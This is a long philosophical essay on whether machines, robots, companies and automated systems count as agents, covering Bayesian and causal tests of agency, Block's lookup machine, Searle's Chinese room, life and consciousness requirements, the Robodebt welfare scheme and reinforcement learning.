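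When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds favored the device hypothesis by more than 200 million to one. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, they favored the agent hypothesis by about 940 to one. They also favored the agent hypothesis, by nearly 100,000 to one, when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a blue balloon 36 steps away. An agent seeking the blue balloon was unlikely to take such a detour, but the balloon was so hard to reach that a simple reactive rule was even less likely to get there.

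In another run the triangle set off towards one balloon and then turned towards another. If an agent has to keep the same goal throughout, the odds are about a trillion to one in favour of the device hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues therefore allowed agents to change goals occasionally, which is reasonable because people do, and the odds for the same path became about 700 trillion to one in favour of the agent hypothesis. The verdict changed only because the experimenters had changed what they meant by an agent.

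They place the thermostat on a "knife edge", because "if it is too cold, start heating" is about as simple as "keep the room near the set temperature". They contrast it with the policy network of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. The network only reacts to the current position, but a mechanical description of it would be a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win" is very short.

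The method runs into difficulty if every possible computer program counts as a device. Some of those programs plan how to reach a goal, so the device hypothesis can account for any agent's behaviour by including one of them. The planning program's description has a fixed length however long the behaviour continues, which limits how strongly the evidence can ever favour the agent hypothesis. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs for the time they take to run, which greatly reduces this problem.

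### A robot and its charger

A smaller example shows how much the starting assumptions matter. Suppose an experimenter blocks a robot's usual way to its charger eight times, with a different obstacle each time, and the robot always gets there by a new route. Suppose also that its chance of success in each trial is 0.9 if it is an agent that wants to recharge, and 0.5 if it is a device that wanders about and turns at walls. Before the experiment, she thinks the odds that it is an agent are 1 to 100.

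If the trials are independent, the probability of eight successes is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43, for the agent and 0.5⁸, or about 0.0039, for the device. The first is about 110 times the second, so the experimenter should multiply her odds by 110. This raises them from 1:100 to about 1.1:1, a probability of 52 per cent. Each success multiplies the odds by 1.8, while a failure would have divided them by five, so seven successes and one failure would have given a probability of only 11 per cent.

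Now suppose the charger sends out a radio signal, and the rival hypothesis is that the robot is a device that moves towards the signal and slides along any wall in its way. Such a device might succeed 80 or 90 per cent of the time. The table gives the probability that the robot is an agent after the same eight successes.

| Device's chance of success per trial | Prior odds 1 to 1 | Prior odds 1 to 100 | Prior odds 1 to 10,000 |
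|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (wanders) | 99% | 52% | 1% |
| 0.8 (follows the signal fairly well) | 72% | 2.5% | 0.03% |
| 0.9 (follows the signal well) | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |

In the bottom row, the eight successes make no difference, and more of the same kind would not either, because they are equally likely under both hypotheses. Against the wandering device, 13 successes in a row would make someone who started with odds of 1 to 100 more than 95 per cent confident that the robot is an agent. So two people can watch the same robot, calculate correctly, and disagree completely about whether it is an agent, because they started with different odds or compared it with different devices.

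Orseau and colleagues accept that the answer depends on the observer, and call it a subjective probability that reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge. Dennett thought it would be intolerable for a thing to be a believer for one observer but not for another, cleverer one. On List's view, the two observers disagree about a single fact, as people often do.

### Changing the consequences

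The experimenter could also intervene by rewiring the charger so that it drains the battery, then giving the robot time to find this out. An agent that wants power should now stay away, while a device that follows the signal will keep coming. If the agent avoids the charger with probability 0.9 in each trial and the signal-follower with probability 0.1, three avoidances multiply the odds that the robot is an agent by 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. Someone who put those odds at 1 to 100 after the first eight trials would now put the probability at 88 per cent.

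Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) build on this idea in *Discovering Agents*, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if those actions had different effects. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit would set a different price if it learned that its customers cared less about price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it is not an agent under this definition.

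Their main example is a mouse on the middle square of three, with ice on the floor. The mouse chooses a side, and with probability 0.75 it ends up there; otherwise it slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, 0.3. A mouse that wants cheese should learn to choose left if the experimenters usually put the cheese on the left instead, or if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice now usually carries the mouse to the side it didn't choose.

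Kenton and colleagues draw a causal diagram with separate variables for the rule the mouse uses to choose, how slippery the ice is and where the cheese is placed. They then test whether changing the ice or the cheese changes the rule. If the rule changes because the mouse's action affects whether it gets cheese, their procedure marks the choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal. The mouse must be able to learn of the change, for instance over repeated trials, because no agent can respond to a change it cannot detect.

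*Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) shows that such experiments can reveal more than an agent's goal. In its example, a doctor changes treatments as the pattern of disease in a population changes. By seeing how the doctor's treatment policy adapts, an observer can work out approximately how common the diseases are and how one causes another. This gives a fairly exact meaning to Dennett's talk of what an agent believes, at least for agents that adapt well.

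The causal test excludes the thermostat. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still switch the cooler on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat and the process that created it, taken together, as an agent. They say the same about most programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program changes its behaviour to gain more of a numerical reward. The training process adapts to consequences, but the finished policy is generally fixed, and they don't count it as an agent by itself.

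They also criticise Orseau and colleagues' approach for considering only what a system actually does, since it could then mistake an accidentally optimal system for an agent. Their rock example is not very good, because "it stays where it is" is about as simple as a device description can be. The criticism is stronger in the case of a complicated system that produces the best response by luck.

### Relative to what?

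According to Orseau and colleagues, AlphaGo's frozen network strongly invites the intentional stance, but according to Kenton and colleagues, it would probably not be an agent by itself. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation for such disagreements in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They argue that whether a system is an agent depends on a frame of reference, meaning a set of choices that someone has to make before the question has an answer.

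They start from a definition in four parts. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. Whether a system meets each part depends on a choice:

- Where does the system end? The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we can count as part of the person or as part of the surroundings, depending on the activity.
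- Which variables belong in the causal model? Kenton and colleagues themselves say that their test finds agents only relative to this choice.
- Which goals count? A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have 20 degrees as its goal, and a rock could have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Any behaviour at all is consistent with a goal on which every outcome is equally good.
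- What counts as adapting? A fixed rule produces different outputs for different inputs, which is adaptation in one sense, but the rule itself never changes.

The last choice largely accounts for the disagreement about AlphaGo. Abel and colleagues also call these choices arbitrary, but their argument shows only that we have to choose, and some choices may still be better than others. They themselves mention Dennett's criterion of usefulness as one possible way to select a frame. The comparison with physics is also incomplete so far. The speed of a train depends on a frame of reference too, but physicists can convert speeds between frames, and they know which quantities are the same in all frames. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that they have neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof of their claim. For now, the claim that agency is frame-dependent is a good reason to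 state our assumptions, but one set of assumptions may still be best.

Others are more doubtful that there is a line between agents and non-agents. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) belongs to a research programme on "as-if" agency, which asks what it means mathematically to treat something as an agent. Its supporters think we should study thermostats even if sceptics are right that thermostats aren't truly agents. One requirement is that if we interpret a system as having certain beliefs now, then after it receives new information we must be able to interpret it as having the beliefs that Bayes' rule would produce. This is a fairly weak condition. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) adds actions and goals, since something that only draws conclusions from its inputs is not yet an agent. (A POMDP is a standard mathematical model of choosing actions when the situation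 is only partly observable.) *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) points out that there are generally many ways to interpret a system as an agent, and questions whether we can separate agents from non-agents in principle.

That doubt is reasonable if an interpretation only has to be consistent. But Dennett also requires it to predict something new, which is why he rejected the consistent beliefs and desires he imagined for the lectern.

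### The machine that looks up its answers

All these tests concern what a system does or would do. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block argued that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible situations, yet only one might be intelligent because of how they process information internally. By intelligence he means having thought or reason at all, which an intentional agent presumably needs.

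Block first makes the view he opposes as strong as he can. In the test Alan Turing proposed, a machine passes if a judge who exchanges typed messages with it cannot tell it from a person. But judges are easy to fool. Joseph Weizenbaum wrote a program of about 200 lines that imitated a psychiatrist by picking out keywords, and his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it privately. Block therefore replaces the judge's verdict with a stricter standard, the ability to give sensible replies to any series of remarks.

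He then describes a machine that meets this standard. Only a finite number of conversations can fit into a limited time, say an hour. Suppose that a very large team of programmers writes down all those in which one side's replies are sensible. Each time someone types a remark, the machine finds a conversation in the list that begins with the exchange so far and prints the next line. It can talk sensibly about anything for an hour just by searching a list. Block concludes that the machine has no intelligence and that the intelligence in its replies is the programmers'. He accepts that Martians could be intelligent even if their internal processes were quite different from ours.

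If Block is right, prediction can mislead us completely. Treating the machine as a well-informed person would predict its replies very well. The comparison between agents and devices would probably go wrong too, since a device description would have to include the whole list. The causal test does better, because the programmers would have written a different list if different replies had been sensible. The machine together with its makers would therefore count as an agent, and this is roughly where Block locates the intelligence.

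An interpretationist can reply that no such machine could exist. If there were only 1,000 possible remarks at each turn, a 30-turn conversation could go in 10⁹⁰ ways, and there are only about 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Dennett makes the general point in *True Believers*, though he does not discuss Block's machine there. As a system's abilities grow, the internal complexity needed to list every case explodes, and the brain must avoid this by using a compact, extendable way of representing things. Anything real that is predictable over a wide enough range must therefore have an internal organisation very unlike a list.

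A language model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello provides some evidence that a system can succeed without a stored list of answers. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, note that the game has far too many positions for the model to memorise, yet it usually produced legal moves. Researchers trained a second program to read the state of each square from the model's internal activity, with an error rate of only 1.7 per cent. Such a program might be picking up information that the model itself never uses. To check this, researchers can alter the activity so that it indicates a different board and see whether the model's moves change to match. Goldstein and Levinstein take the results of such experiments as evidence that the model relies on an internal representation of the board, though representing the board falls far short of wanting to win.

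Block can grant that his machine is physically impossible, because his claim is about what intelligence is and needs only a coherent description of something that behaves perfectly without thinking. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a published reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but attributes this to its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. On this view, the machine is like a suitor reciting love poetry that someone else is whispering to him, since it only gives answers that others supplied. But a listener who can't hear the whispering can't tell this from the words alone, so the reply works only if "behaviour" includes where the words come from.

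Someone who defines belief by prediction can only say that the machine, if it existed, would have beliefs. List's version doesn't require this. He can say that the machine would give us excellent but misleading evidence of agency, just as a driving licence is misleading evidence of being able to drive when its holder can't.

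## Must an agent be alive or conscious?

Block thought his machine would behave perfectly and still have no mind. Anyone who agrees has to say what else an agent needs. Two common answers are consciousness and life, or at least the kind of organisation that living things have. Either requirement would exclude most or all existing machines. The two requirements differ, because few people think a bacterium is conscious, and a conscious robot, if one were possible, would not have to be biologically alive.

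The demands for life and for consciousness also tend to concern different kinds of agency. People who say an agent must be alive are mostly asking about minimal agency, the weakest kind that still differs from merely causing something, while people who say it must be conscious are mostly asking about understanding or moral agency.

### Three conditions

In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde complain that most definitions of "agent", including Russell and Norvig's, rely on words like "act" and "perceive" without explaining them. They start from a description they hope is uncontroversial: an agent is a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derive three conditions: individuality, interactional asymmetry and normativity.

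Individuality means that the agent marks itself off from its surroundings. We can call a table, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but only our interest in them makes them one thing. If every agent needed an observer to draw its boundary, that observer would need another observer, and so on. A living cell avoids this regress because its own chemistry produces the membrane around it. The philosopher Hans Jonas held that an organism has an identity of its own, unlike an artefact, which gets its identity from the people who recognise it.

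Interactional asymmetry means that the agent is the source of its activity. We might say that the agent has to supply the energy, but a gliding bird leaves most of that to the wind. We might instead measure whether the agent or the environment has more influence on the other, but someone who dives off a cliff moves almost exactly like someone who falls off it. Barandiaran and colleagues therefore say that an agent changes the terms on which it and its environment affect each other:

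dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S)

S is the state of the agent, E is the state of the environment, and Q is the set of conditions that govern how they interact. The equations for S and E are symmetric between agent and environment, but the equation for p is not, because it describes the agent altering p, a part of Q, during some interval T. The diver does this by pushing off from the rock, and then falls under gravity. They admit that a modeller can often choose whether to treat something as a change in the conditions or as an ordinary influence, so the choice of frame, which Abel and colleagues emphasise, matters here too.

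Normativity means that the agent's activity can succeed or fail by the agent's own standard. A planet cannot fail to obey the law of gravity, but a bacterium swimming towards sugar can fail to reach it, which is bad for the bacterium because it will fall apart without food. The standard comes from the bacterium's own need to persist, not from a biologist's opinion.

The test cases in *Defining Agency* show why no condition is enough without the others.

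| Case | Individuality | Asymmetry | Normativity | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Cell during passive osmosis | Yes | No | Yes, if the result benefits it | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kitten whose mother is warming it | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the full definition, an agent is a network of processes, each of which depends on at least one other, enables at least one other, and would run down if isolated. The agent must also adjust its interactions with the environment in ways that help keep some of those processes going.

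This definition does not mention life. Barandiaran and colleagues hold that an organism that has to regulate its interactions with its environment is an agent, but that an agent need not be alive. The processes in the network might be chemical reactions, patterns of brain activity or social habits. Moreno and Etxeberria (2005) connect agency more closely with metabolism. They argue that in the most basic natural agents, building oneself and acting on the environment are two aspects of one organisation, and we can separate them only in thought.

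### The robot at its charger

The robot that finds its way to a charger is a hard case for this definition, which seems to include it if read literally. The battery powers the motors, the motors take the robot to the charger, and the charger refills the battery. Each process depends on another and enables another, and all would stop if one did. The robot keeps them going by turning towards the charger when the battery is low.

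The first argument against robot agency is that a robot does not maintain its own body. A starved bacterium decomposes, but a robot with a flat battery can sit in a cupboard for a year and work again once recharged. Recharging keeps the robot running but does not maintain its wheels, casing or circuits, which people made and which hold together without the robot doing anything. On Jonas's view, the robot therefore has no identity of its own.

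Another question is whose norm the robot follows. Suppose an engineer programmed it to return when the battery falls to 20 per cent. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a system which only satisfies norms imposed from outside, for instance by maximising a fixed function, is not a model of agency. They also count a component inside the system as an outside constraint if it regulates by a fixed norm regardless of what the rest of the system is doing. A simple battery monitor fits that description, but an animal's reflex may fit it too, and they list reflexes among the problems they have not solved.

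A defender of the robot can point out that the bacterium didn't choose its norms either, since natural selection shaped them. The best reply is that a norm's origin matters less than what now depends on meeting it. If the bacterium stops finding sugar, it will soon die, whereas a robot that fails to meet its norms will only be switched off. So the dispute is about whether a thing can have norms of its own when only its activity is at risk. *Defining Agency* makes this hard to rule out, because it allows norms that arise from the need to maintain a habit or a coherent pattern of behaviour.

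Language models are an easier case. *Transforming Agency* (Barandiaran and Almendros, 2024) denies that they are autonomous agents. A bad answer does not endanger the network that produced it, and the network's weights stay the same whether or not it runs.

Some philosophers say that robots cannot be agents because agency requires metabolism. Meincke (2018) examines this claim in *Bio-agency and the possibility of artificial agents*. Bio-agency is the adaptive behaviour of organisms, with norms that arise from their biological autonomy. Meincke accepts that the bio-agency approach brings out important differences between organisms and existing robots, but she finds the metabolism requirement too strong. She argues that neither the evidence nor the concept of agency justifies extending the requirement from agency as we know it to agency as it could be.

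All the clearest agents we know of metabolise, but this does not show that every agent must. That conclusion requires the premise that only metabolism can give a thing norms of its own. The best argument for the premise is that living things are precarious and must act to survive, but a machine that had to keep rebuilding its own parts would be precarious too.

### Groups and their living members

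*I Act Therefore I Live?* (Tomczyk, 2024) applies the three conditions to things that are not alive as wholes. One example is a person using a phone or computer to solve a problem. The person and the device affect each other so continuously that we can treat them as a single system. Tomczyk concludes that this system can be an agent, although only the human part is alive.

She reaches the same conclusion about certain groups. A queue, for example, makes people wait their turn, although no one in it has that power alone, and its members maintain the norm they follow. But a group's individuality is harder to establish. John Mingers objects that a cell produces its own parts, but a group doesn't produce its members, who can leave it or belong to several groups at once. The sociologist Niklas Luhmann avoided this problem by saying that a social system consists of communications, not people, and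 that communications produce further communications. Mingers replies that Luhmann never properly explained how communications arise from the people who make them.

Tomczyk concedes that a group's living members are directly responsible for the group meeting the conditions of asymmetry and normativity. She therefore shows that an agent need not be alive as a whole, but leaves open whether an agent could have no living parts.

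Her argument also creates a problem for the individuality condition. She accepts Fred Cummins's suggestion that if we treat the cat and her kitten as one system, the source of the kitten's movement lies inside that system, and the feline family becomes an agent. But the condition was supposed to ensure that an agent's boundaries don't depend on an observer. It no longer does this if observers can redraw the boundaries to suit their research.

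Meincke (2023) has since argued, in *The Metaphysics of Living Consciousness*, that life is experiential by nature because it is inherently purposive. If so, even simple organisms have some kind of experience, and whatever meets the demand for life also partly meets the demand for consciousness. This claim is much stronger than the three conditions support, since none of them refers to experience.

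### The Chinese room

John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) contains the best-known argument that a computer program cannot understand anything. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese characters and a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese, and he uses the rules to choose which characters to pass back, going only by their shapes. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he doesn't understand them.

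According to Searle, a computer running a program is in the same position, because it too handles symbols by their form alone. If following the rules doesn't make him understand Chinese, running a program isn't enough to make a computer understand it. The argument covers more than Block's did, because Searle's rule book can contain any program, however compact, and not only a gigantic list. Searle accepted that some machines can think, since he regarded the brain as a biological machine. But he held that a machine would need causal powers like the brain's to do so, and that a program alone cannot supply them.

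The argument depends on a distinction between original and derived intentionality. Intentionality here means being about something. A road sign has derived intentionality, because it is about a bend ahead only if people use it that way. A driver's belief that there is a bend ahead is about the bend without anyone else interpreting it, so its intentionality is original. For Searle, the symbols in the room are about something only for the Chinese speakers outside. If he is right, a language-model agent's note "find the cheapest train" does not express an aim of the system's own, and the system is not an intentional agent, though it could still be an agent of some weaker kind.

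One of the replies Searle discussed, the systems reply, holds that the man does not understand Chinese but the whole system of man, rules and paper does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. But a supporter of the reply can say that the memorised program understands Chinese while the man who carries it out does not, much as one computer can run two programs without either having access to the other's data. Searle found this absurd, but the story provides no further argument for someone who doesn't share his reaction.

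In the robot reply, the program controls a body with cameras and limbs, so its symbols are regularly connected to the things they stand for. Searle answered that the man in the room would receive the camera's signals as more meaningless characters. But the dispute is over whether the robot would understand them, even though the man would not.

Both replies fit well with functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. For example, the belief that it is raining is a state that seeing rain normally causes and that, together with a wish to stay dry, makes someone take an umbrella. If functionalism is correct, a machine whose states play these roles has beliefs, whatever it is made of. Functionalists and Searle therefore rely on opposite premises about whether there is more to having a belief than its causal role. Enactivists, who think that cognition arises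 from a body's interaction with its environment, also reject functionalism. Tomczyk explains that they object that it neglects the physical details of the body.

In *Evolution, Error, and Intentionality* (1987), Dennett attacked the distinction between original and derived intentionality. Suppose you want to see the twenty-fifth century, so you have yourself frozen inside a robot that will find energy and avoid danger for 400 years. By Searle's standard, the robot's aims are only derived from yours. But on Richard Dawkins's account of evolution, people are survival machines for their genes, so our aims would be derived too. A follower of Searle can reply that genes and natural selection don't literally want anything, so there was no earlier purpose for ours to derive from. That is a good reply, but we still need to explain how original intentionality arose from processes that had none, and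 why the same could not happen in a machine.

A speaker in Public Seminar (2025) says that Searle's criticism "absolutely" stands and that talk of AI understanding is a new form of animism, like seeing faces in clouds. The tendency to see minds in things may well explain why people would believe that machines understand even if they didn't. Heider and Simmel's viewers saw intentions even in moving geometric shapes. But this tendency doesn't show that the belief is false, because people are also quick to see minds in other people, who do have them.

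### Himma on blame

In *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), Kenneth Einar Himma argues that a machine would have to be conscious to be a moral agent. On the standard account he defends, a moral agent is accountable for what it does, which requires the ability to choose freely and to deliberate about right and wrong. Himma finds it hard to make sense of either ability in something without consciousness. He adds that praise, blame and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel things like pride and shame. His argument leaves open whether a machine could be conscious, and whether an unconscious machine could act in some weaker sense. Some Catholic writers argue in a similar way from a person's interiority.

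Himma's argument depends on the premise that accountability makes no sense without feeling. Ordinary people may disagree, since respondents in Gray and colleagues' survey linked deserving punishment much more closely to planning and self-control than to feeling, though they might be confused about what punishment is for. Companies are also an obvious problem for the premise, because a fine can change what a company does without making the company ashamed.

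### Companies

Christian List and Philip Pettit argue in *Group Agency* (2011) that companies, courts and states can be agents in their own right. Their definition of an agent is essentially the one List later applied to AI, and their first example is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright.

List and Pettit use a voting problem to answer the objection that a company's "beliefs" are just a summary of what its members believe. Suppose three directors agree that the firm should build a factory if, and only if, demand will grow and the firm can afford it. Ann thinks both are true. Ben thinks demand will grow but the firm can't afford the factory. Carla thinks the firm can afford it but demand won't grow. The board votes two to one that demand will grow, two to one that the firm can afford the factory, and two to one against building it. Under the rule the directors agreed on, the third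 result contradicts the first two.

To act consistently, the company needs a procedure for avoiding such contradictions. Its directors might vote only on the two reasons and let the conclusion follow, but the company would then build a factory that most of them oppose. So we can't always infer a company's judgement from its members' opinions on the same question, which is a reason to attribute the judgement to the company.

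In *What is it like to be a group agent?* (2018), List also tentatively argues that group agents have no consciousness of their own. If both claims are right, some intentional agents are not conscious. List's *Group agency and artificial intelligence* develops the parallel between group agents and machines, and tentatively defends the view that AI systems, like companies, might qualify as responsible agents under certain conditions.

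Someone who demands consciousness can reply that every decision a company makes passes through conscious people. The company lacks a *single* consciousness, but its agency still depends on conscious beings. This reply considerably weakens the parallel with machines. But it also changes the demand, since an agent no longer has to be conscious itself as long as conscious beings do the relevant work inside it. *Understanding Artificial Agency* (Dung, 2025) drops the demand altogether and compares AI systems by their goal-directedness, autonomy, direct effect on the world, long-term planning and ability to act for reasons.

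### Agency without intelligence

The philosopher Luciano Floridi agrees with Searle that present machines understand nothing, but thinks they are agents all the same. In *AI as Agency Without Intelligence*, Floridi (2023) says that language models do not think, reason or understand, and that they succeed by processing the form of texts statistically. He writes, "We have liberated agency from intelligence." Unlike a sea wave, ChatGPT can learn to have different or better effects, because its makers used reinforcement learning to improve its replies.

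Part of his evidence was that ChatGPT made silly mistakes, such as failing to name "Laura's mother's only daughter". He acknowledged that such errors tend to disappear as models improve, so they can't support a lasting conclusion. He needs something like Searle's premise that processing form is not enough for understanding to say that even a model without these errors understands nothing. He also needs the premise that acting successfully and learning to do better are enough for agency if he is to say that the model is still an agent.

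van Lier (2023), in *Understanding Large Language Models through the Lens of Artificial Agency*, questions both parts of Floridi's view. She argues that a language model produces meaningful text only together with a user who writes the prompts and judges the results. The agent is therefore the model and the user together, and it isn't free of intelligence because the user is intelligent. This describes someone drafting a letter with a chatbot quite well. It is less convincing for a language-model agent that takes one instruction and then carries out dozens of steps, and less convincing again for the systems that interest Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, in which AI agents deal with one another without human mediation.

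Van Lier also objects that Floridi's notion of an agent is too broad. In 2004 he and Jeff Sanders defined an agent as a system that initiates a change in its environment, and they accepted that on this definition an earthquake is as much an agent as a person. Van Lier says that "agent" then means no more than "cause". She would call something an agent only if things can be "up to" it. But Floridi and Sanders went on to require that an agent be interactive, autonomous and adaptable, which an earthquake is not, as the comparison with the wave also shows. Van Lier's own proposal is also difficult to apply. She describes laboratories in which an AI system generates hypotheses and runs experiments on a robotic platform, and leaves open whether this is autonomy or only a high level of automation.

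Floridi has kept to his position. *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, Moritz College of Law's announcement of a later lecture by him, describes AI as a radically new kind of agency, with no understanding, intention or genuine reasoning. Campedelli reports that Floridi also distinguishes this agency from the purposefulness of living things, mechanical determinism and human intentionality. Since AI has no intentions on this view, its agency can't be intentional. Floridi and a follower of Davidson may therefore agree on every fact about a machine and disagree only about whether to say that it acts.

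### What the demands do to companies and to God

Each demand has consequences for things other than machines. The table takes God as theists commonly describe him, without assuming that he exists.

| Demand | Language-model agent | Company | God |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metabolism | Fails | Fails as a whole, though its members pass | Fails |
| Norms that arise from a need to persist | Fails, according to *Transforming Agency* | Disputed | Fails |
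| Original intentionality | Disputed | Disputed, since it may borrow its members' | Passes |
| Consciousness | Doubtful | Fails as a whole, if List is right | Passes, if God is aware of what he knows and wills |
| Success and learning, without understanding | Passes | Passes | Fails, if God cannot change |

Theists commonly hold that God has no body and cannot cease to exist. Such a God has no metabolism and could not act for the sake of survival. So anyone who says that *all* agency depends on life, or on the need to persist, has to deny that God could act, even if acting doesn't require a body. Theists can accept the three conditions as an account of how creatures come to be agents, but then the conditions don't define action and can't be used to exclude machines by definition.

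Requiring consciousness suits most theists better, since they believe that God knows what he is doing, but it is hard to apply to companies. If a company counts as an agent only because its members are conscious, then a machine and its conscious user could together count as an agent too, as van Lier says they do. If the company itself must be conscious, then it is probably not an agent, and only its employees sign contracts and build factories.

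## Do automated decision systems and learning programs act?

A welfare office, like a company, acts through its employees, but it may also give part of their work to a program. When a benefit-scoring program delays someone's payment, people naturally say that "the algorithm decided". A worked example helps show how much of that is true.

### From a claim to a letter

Suppose a claimant reports an income of 1,000 a month and pays 700 in rent. Three people live in her household, and officials have corrected two of her earlier claims. The program multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the points.

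| Input | Value | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rent divided by income | 0.7 | 40 | 28 |
| Earlier corrections | 2 | 10 | 20 |
| People in the household | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| Score | | | 54 |

The threshold is 50, so the program flags the claim, the payment system holds her money, and a printer produces a letter asking for bank statements. With only one earlier correction she would have scored 44, and the office would have paid her as usual.

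People made several decisions before she applied. Developers chose which facts to use. Officials had marked old claims as correct or incorrect, and the developers ran a procedure that adjusted the weights until the incorrect claims mostly got the high scores. A manager set the threshold at 50, perhaps because that would flag 600 claims a month, the most the inspectors could handle. Someone also decided to withhold claimants' money during an inquiry, although the office could have paid them and investigated afterwards.

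But none of these people decided anything about this claimant, because they had never heard of her. The comparison of 54 with 50 decided her case only in the sense that a coin toss decides which team kicks off. Nobody considered her claim and made up their mind about it. The fact that no person did so doesn't mean that the program did. If a shop's door locks itself at five, a customer who arrives a minute later can't get in. The owner chose the closing time, but nobody considered that customer.

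An official who reads the file before the letter goes out and can overrule the score makes a decision about the claimant, though this is doubtful if she approves 300 letters an hour.

### Robodebt

The Australian government ran a much larger system, Robodebt, without that official to recover supposed overpayments of social security. According to Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*, it ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and produced $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people.

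According to The Conversation's *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, the robodebt system compared old records of benefit payments with income tax returns, picked out discrepancies and calculated overpayments automatically, which reduced the amount of human investigation. But a tax return gives income for a whole year, while a person's benefit depended on what she earned each fortnight, so the system spread the year's income evenly across the fortnights.

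Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights. Her income for the year is $26,000, an average of $1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above $200. She earned nothing while claiming, so she was entitled to the full $500. Her average income would entitle her to only 500 − 0.5 × 800 = $100. The calculated overpayment is therefore $400 a fortnight, or $5,200 in total, although she owes nothing.

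The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme examined the scheme's use of automated decision-making and data matching. It found that the scheme gave inaccurate results and broke the income rules of the Social Security Act, according to the summary in APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commision* (2024). The government had already reduced every debt based wholly or partly on averaging to zero in 2020.

The Commission also found that, in the scheme's online phase, there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). So nobody considered whether the woman in the example really owed $5,200, and there is no sign that the software did either. The Commission describes a set of business rules with "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action" (quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls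 for automated decision-making review body*). A debt collector who wants money and gets no answer to a letter may telephone, or check whether the debt is real. The rules provided for neither option. Saying that Robodebt "wanted" to recover money predicts nothing that the rules don't already predict, which was Dennett's complaint about the lectern.

The calculation didn't need a computer. BTW Media points out that income averaging was older than the automation, and that the new elements were the scale, the online process and the expectation that recipients would supply their old pay details. It also says that Australian law provides for computer-made decisions under the control of the department's head, the Secretary. "Decision" here can mean an output with legal effect, whether or not anything weighed the case. Later inquiries into blame have accordingly been about people, including the six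 whom the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026) investigated.

### Learning from reward

A program trained by reinforcement learning is a better candidate for agency. At each step it receives a description of its situation, called the state, and produces an output, called an action. It then receives a number, the reward, along with a new state. Training is meant to find a policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward in the long run, which may mean giving up some reward now.

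Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, explains how a common method called Q-learning does this. The program stores a value Q(s, a) for each action *a* in each state *s*, which estimates all the reward that will follow from taking that action. After every action it calculates how wrong the estimate was:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward the program has just received, and Q(s′, a′) is the stored value of the best action in the new state. The discount factor γ, usually a little below 1, makes later rewards count for less. The program then corrects the old value by part of the error.

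Suppose that in one room a program can go left, which earns 1 point and ends the game, or right, which earns nothing but leads to a second room with a lever worth 10 points. All stored values start at 0, γ is 0.9, and the program corrects half of each error. On the first trip to the right, going right earns nothing and its value stays at 0, but the value of pulling the lever rises to 5. On the second trip, the error for going right is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5, so the value of going right rises to 2.25. The value of going left can never exceed 1, so the program will now tend to go right, although that move has never earned a point.

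Butlin thinks this kind of learning separates agents from other things. He starts from the philosopher Fred Dretske's theory, which he illustrates with a bird that learns to eat red pellets. A state of the bird's visual system occurs when red pellets are in view, and learning connects that state to pecking because of this correlation. According to Dretske, the pecking is then an action. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets the same conditions. Training gave it an internal pattern that occurs with pictures of pandas and causes the output "panda", but few people would say that it acts.

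AlexNet learned by supervised learning, in which trainers supply the right answer for each input and the program's output does not affect which input comes next. In reinforcement learning, outputs do affect later inputs, and the program learns to exploit this. Butlin therefore proposes that an agent is something whose outputs result from learning that is sensitive to instrumental value, meaning how useful an output is for getting reward later. Going right in the example has this kind of value. Sripada, in *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, likewise calls reinforcement learning the basis for agency in artificial systems.

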